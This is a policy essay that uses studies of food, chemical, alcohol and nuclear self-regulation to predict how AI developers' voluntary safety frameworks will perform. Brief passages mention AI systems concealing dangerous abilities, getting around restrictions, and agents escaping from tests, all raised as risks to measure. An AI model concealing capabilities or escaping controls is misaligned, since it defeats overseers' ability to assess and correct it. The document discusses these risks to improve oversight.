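The food evidence is probably a better guide to some AI safety commitments than to others. A voluntary programme in the American chemical industry seems to have reduced accidents, which are expensive for the company that has them, but it did not reduce pollution, which mostly harms other people. AI frameworks cover both kinds of harm.

The inference from food to AI has three premises:

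1. Food pledges and AI frameworks have the same structure, in which companies write and mostly check their own promises.
2. Companies in both industries have similar incentives. They want to look responsible and avoid regulation while giving up as little business as possible.
3. This structure and these incentives explain why the food pledges fell short, so the cause was nothing peculiar to food.

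If all three premises are true, frameworks should fall short in similar ways. Anyone can check the first by reading the texts. The way such promises begin gives some support to the second. Trade associations have mostly imposed environmental codes in industries the public distrusts, as Jennifer Nash observed, and food companies made pledges mainly where they faced political pressure. The third needs evidence from other industries.

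### Pollution and accidents in the chemical industry

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but let each company decide how far to cut its pollution. Companies assessed their own progress, and during the programme's first decade the association expelled none of them for falling short.

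*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested the programme using data from 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. It used the emissions reports that plants had to file with the US Environmental Protection Agency, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. It compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of product.

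The industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half, but members improved no faster than non-members. Members appeared to improve more slowly in some of the models, but this gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. As with American food advertising, the improvement was large, but most of it would probably have happened without the voluntary programme.

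Non-members' progress sped up after the programme began, and King and Lenox suggest the programme may have drawn public attention to them. If so, comparing members with non-members understates what the programme achieved. The proposed comparison between AI developers with and without frameworks has the same weakness.

In a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) examined 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside it.

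The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Their main estimate is that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69 percent. When they matched members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members, the estimate was only 0.66.

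The smaller estimate is easier to believe. According to figures in the presentation *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the larger one implies that members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year without the programme, compared with 1.12 at other companies' plants. Members may well have run more dangerous plants, but a nearly fourfold difference is large. The larger estimate is also significant only at the 10 percent level, and the programme had no clear effect on fatal accidents.

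Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast to what companies had to gain. Preventing accidents reduces insurance and liability costs, and managers can prevent many of them by focusing more on safety. Cutting pollution often requires expensive equipment, and some of the pollutants were unregulated, so a company gained little by emitting less.

The industry later strengthened the programme. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 members also needed third-party certification. King wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that his more recent research seemed to show a positive effect from these changes.

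Two studies tested certification directly, and neither found a benefit. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Both studies could have missed a modest benefit, but they are still a warning about the audits that Illinois will require of AI developers.

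Companies may value such a programme even if it doesn't reduce harm. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company hurt other chemical companies less after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its members by changing what the public thinks, without fixing the underlying problem.

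### Alcohol advertising

The alcohol industry's codes are the closest parallel to food pledges. They restrict the content of advertisements and usually allow them only where at most 30 percent of the audience is underage.

Noel, Babor and Robaina (2017) reviewed 96 publications from around the world in *Industry self-regulation of alcohol marketing* and report that young people's exposure to alcohol advertising grew over time even as companies complied better with the audience thresholds. A threshold similar to the one in food pledges therefore failed in a similar way for alcohol, which supports the expectation that many AI incidents will fall outside what frameworks clearly cover.

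The evidence on content is also negative, but less reliable. Nineteen of the publications tested advertisements against a code, and all reported violations. Fifteen concluded that self-regulation was ineffective, and none concluded that it was effective. However, five had picked advertisements that the researchers already suspected of breaking the code, so their violation rates of 100 percent can't show how common violations are. In the studies that used random samples or complete surveys, violation rates ranged from 12 to 86 percent on television and from zero to 52 percent in magazines.

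Some researchers have tested industry complaints boards by sending them alcohol advertisements that a panel had already judged to break the code. *Does industry self-regulation protect young people from exposure to alcohol marketing?* (Noel and Babor, 2016) describes an Australian test from 2004 and 2005 in which the board upheld none of 14 complaints. In five European countries, boards upheld 24 percent of 199 complaints. Meanwhile, the British advertising regulator reported 99.7 percent compliance for alcohol advertisements in 2009. The panels may have read the codes too strictly, and not every board upheld so few complaints. In Denmark, a campaign group won 37 of its 59.

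In the American spirits industry, complaints from competitors were 12.7 times as likely to succeed as complaints from outsiders, according to a campaign group's report that Noel and Babor cite. AI developers could check one another's claims, since they have the expertise and a commercial reason to look. But spirits companies with a representative on the board that judged complaints were less likely to lose a case, so a board run by AI developers might favour its own members.

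None of this shows how the codes affected drinking. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol use* (Guindon, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined 32 reviews and found too little evidence to draw any conclusion about marketing rules, voluntary or otherwise. For food, Boyland and colleagues also found very little evidence on what children ate. In both industries, researchers know much more about advertising than about health.

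### Nuclear power and the conditions for success

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. King and Lenox cite a 1994 study by Joseph Rees, who judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. INPO evaluated its own members but had the backing of a government regulator. It twice passed its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

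Rees's study is weaker evidence than the chemical research. Serious nuclear accidents are rare, and government regulation could have reduced the risk without INPO. But his explanation is plausible. The industry had few companies, regulation limited the competition between them, and the commission could punish a member that ignored INPO.

| Promise | What a failure costs the company | Who could penalise it | Result |
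|---|---|---|---|
| Food pledges | Little | Mainly the pledge's own office | High compliance, limited effect on what children see |
| Alcohol codes | Little | Mainly industry boards | Frequent violations, rising youth exposure |
| Responsible Care, pollution | Little for unregulated pollutants | The trade association, which rarely used its power | Members improved no faster |
| Responsible Care, accidents | Damage, liability and insurance | Workplace safety regulators | Probably fewer accidents |
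| INPO | A possible shutdown | The nuclear regulator | Lower risk, according to Rees |

The voluntary programmes did best where failure was expensive for the company and a regulator could step in. These two conditions mostly occurred together, so five cases can't show which mattered more. King's essay in Tuck School of Business puts penalties first, followed by impartial checks and a forum for revising the rules. It also describes an agreement that worked in large part because of self-interest. Fishermen at Port Lincoln in Australia agreed to catch less and made more money, because their future catches depended on the fish they left in the sea.

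In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) expects three problems when a self-regulation program has no penalties: poor performers join to improve their image, members adopt the rules on paper without doing the work, and companies benefit from improvements that others pay for. King and Lenox found signs of the first problem in the chemical industry, where companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members.

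### Earlier comparisons with AI

Stelling and colleagues had already measured AI frameworks against risk management in aviation, nuclear power and finance, but their comparison was about what a good framework should contain. The food, chemical and alcohol studies examine what happened after companies made their promises.

A study of twelve AI companies' safety frameworks found the most room for quick improvement in governance. A framework that combined the companies' best governance provisions would score 75 percent, but the median company scored 20 percent. The study suggests that developers can copy governance practices from older industries, such as putting an executive in charge of risk, more easily than methods for analysing AI's risks, which researchers are still inventing. The median score for having such an executive was zero.

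Stelling and colleagues also warn against relying on accidents to improve safety practices, as older industries such as aviation and nuclear power have done. Some AI harms could be global or irreversible. Unlike food products, AI systems might also conceal dangerous abilities or get around restrictions.

### What outsiders can see

Unlike television advertisements, most internal use of AI models is not public. King and Lenox describe voluntary programmes as a possible "smoke screen" that works only while outsiders can't judge how each member performs. They could judge this in the chemical industry because the law required plants to report their emissions.

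Secrecy is another reason to expect AI developers to admit to breaking very few of their commitments. Secrecy also makes it harder to test whether independent raters will find more breaches than developers admit, since raters can't find a breach without evidence. Incidents during developers' internal use of their models are the most likely to fall outside a framework and probably the least likely to become public.

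Employees of AI companies could reveal some of what outsiders can't see. A developer that expects its staff to speak out has a reason to admit a breach first, which weakens the expectation that developers will admit few breaches. But OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may discourage other employees from speaking out.

### Rare disasters

A child can see several advertisements for unhealthy food in a day, and any harm builds up over years. The disasters that AI frameworks are meant to prevent may never happen, so a period without one is weak evidence that the frameworks work.

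Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5 percent a year without good safeguards and 1 percent with them. The chance of three years without a catastrophe is then:

without good safeguards: 0.95³ ≈ 86 percent

with good safeguards: 0.99³ ≈ 97 percent

Three quiet years are likely either way, even though the safeguards in this example remove four-fifths of the risk.

The chemical studies show that measuring rare events takes a lot of data. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had 23,780 observations, each covering one plant for one year, and still couldn't establish an effect on fatal accidents. At one observation per developer per year, a dozen AI developers would need almost 2,000 years to produce as many. Researchers therefore have to measure more common events, such as how often outsiders get past a model's safeguards or how often an agent escapes from a test. These measures are useful only if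 they are related to the risk of a catastrophe, and nobody has established that they are.

Because serious accidents are rare, a developer that skips precautions will usually avoid one, and its managers may conclude that the precautions were unnecessary. This is one reason to expect developers to loosen a promise when it is about to restrict an important model.

### What a disaster would cost the developer

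Many food companies sell unhealthy food, so a pledge that stopped children from wanting it would cost them money. But an AI catastrophe would hurt the developer as well as everyone else. This difference is the best reason to expect frameworks to work better than food pledges, and the chemical accident results support it.

Developers that fear a disaster have a reason to put a dangerous model in a high risk class, as OpenAI did with Astra, so outsiders may disagree with their classifications less often than the food evidence predicts. Developers with frameworks may also pull further ahead of the others than signatories of the food pledge did.

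But a developer would bear only part of the cost. If a company worth $500 billion caused $5 trillion in damage, its shareholders could lose at most $500 billion. Safeguards also cost money immediately, while the disaster they are meant to prevent may never happen.

Incentives also differ between commitments. A developer loses a valuable product if thieves steal its model's weights, but if someone uses the model to defraud strangers, most of the loss falls on the victims. The chemical evidence suggests that developers will do better at preventing theft than at preventing this kind of misuse, unless the law makes them pay for the victims' losses. Outside raters could check this by scoring commitments on theft separately from commitments on misuse.

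### Competitors and government testers

The AI industry, like nuclear power, has a few leading companies. Small groups can agree on rules more easily, and one member may gain enough from the industry's good reputation to do more than its share to protect it. A serious incident at one developer could bring regulation on all of them, so each has some reason to care how the others behave.

However, nuclear operators competed less with one another than AI developers, which are racing to release the best model. Anthropic gave this competition as a reason for dropping its promise to pause. Competition is therefore another reason to expect companies to loosen their promises near a threshold, and the small number of companies probably doesn't offset it.

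Government testing institutes give AI another advantage over food. They employ specialists who can find dangerous abilities that a company missed or played down. A developer that expects such a test has less incentive to understate its model's risk class, which is another reason to expect fewer disagreements. But King and Lenox thought self-regulation might need informed outsiders who can also impose penalties, and the institutes can't shut down a project the way the nuclear regulator shut down a plant.

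### The speed of change

Food recipes change slowly, as the sugary cereals on the American pledge's approved list show, but an AI developer may release a much more capable model within months. A threshold that seemed distant can then apply to its best product.

Developers therefore need to revise their frameworks more often than food companies revise pledges, and many of those revisions will be reasonable. But frequent revision also gives developers more chances to loosen a commitment just before it matters. A developer that can't predict its next model also has a reason to avoid precise promises, which is further reason to expect laws to improve reporting more than standards of conduct.

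Research may also arrive too late. Third-party certification became mandatory in the chemical industry in 2005, and the two studies of its effects appeared in journals in 2018 and 2019. SaferAI's rating of Anthropic's framework was out of date within about two months. Evaluators of AI frameworks will have to publish partial results quickly and keep a copy of every version of each framework.

### Bias among researchers and in industry reports

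Many researchers who study food pledges want governments to regulate food marketing. Boyland and colleagues recommended that policymakers prioritise mandatory rules, although they had rated the certainty of the evidence on exposure as very low. None of the 44 studies in their review had explicit food industry funding. That removes one source of bias, but may also mean that few of the researchers were inclined to look for where pledges had succeeded.

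Researchers can influence a result by choosing what to report. The Global Food Research Program's review, subtitled "Empty pledges", reports that nearly 80 percent of Canadian signatories' television advertisements in 2016 were for less healthy products. The figure comes from a study by Potvin Kent and colleagues, which also found that the share was 93 percent three years earlier. The review leaves out the earlier figure, so its readers would not learn that the share had fallen.

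The alcohol research has similar problems. Noel or Babor helped write at least five of the 19 studies of marketing codes that they then reviewed. The Institute of Alcohol Studies, which helped fund the journal supplement containing the review, quoted Chris Brookes of the UK Health Forum as saying that none of more than 100 studies supported self-regulation. Most of the publications in the review never tested an advertisement against a code, so his claim is less damning than it sounds.

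Industry reports are at least as selective. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) lists a 6 percent reduction in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017 but gives no figure for other companies, so readers can't tell whether the programme made a difference. The council claims elsewhere that members' employee safety record is almost three times better than that of the chemical industry as a whole, but members may have been safer to begin with. BBB National Programs also left out other companies' results when it credited signatories with a 98 percent cut in advertising on children's programmes.

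Most of the figures on both sides are accurate, and the bias comes mainly from which ones people choose to cite. Independent researchers usually publish enough for others to find what they left out, which is a big advantage. Researchers who criticise self-regulation reported both the fall in American children's exposure and the improvement in Canadian advertising. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied one chemical programme twice and reported a failure on pollution and a success on accidents, which is a particularly good sign of fairness.

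The people who rate AI frameworks may have similar leanings, and AI companies have an interest in good ratings. Researchers could reduce the problem by publishing their measures before collecting data and inviting developers to object. A company that objects only after seeing a bad result would then have a weaker case.
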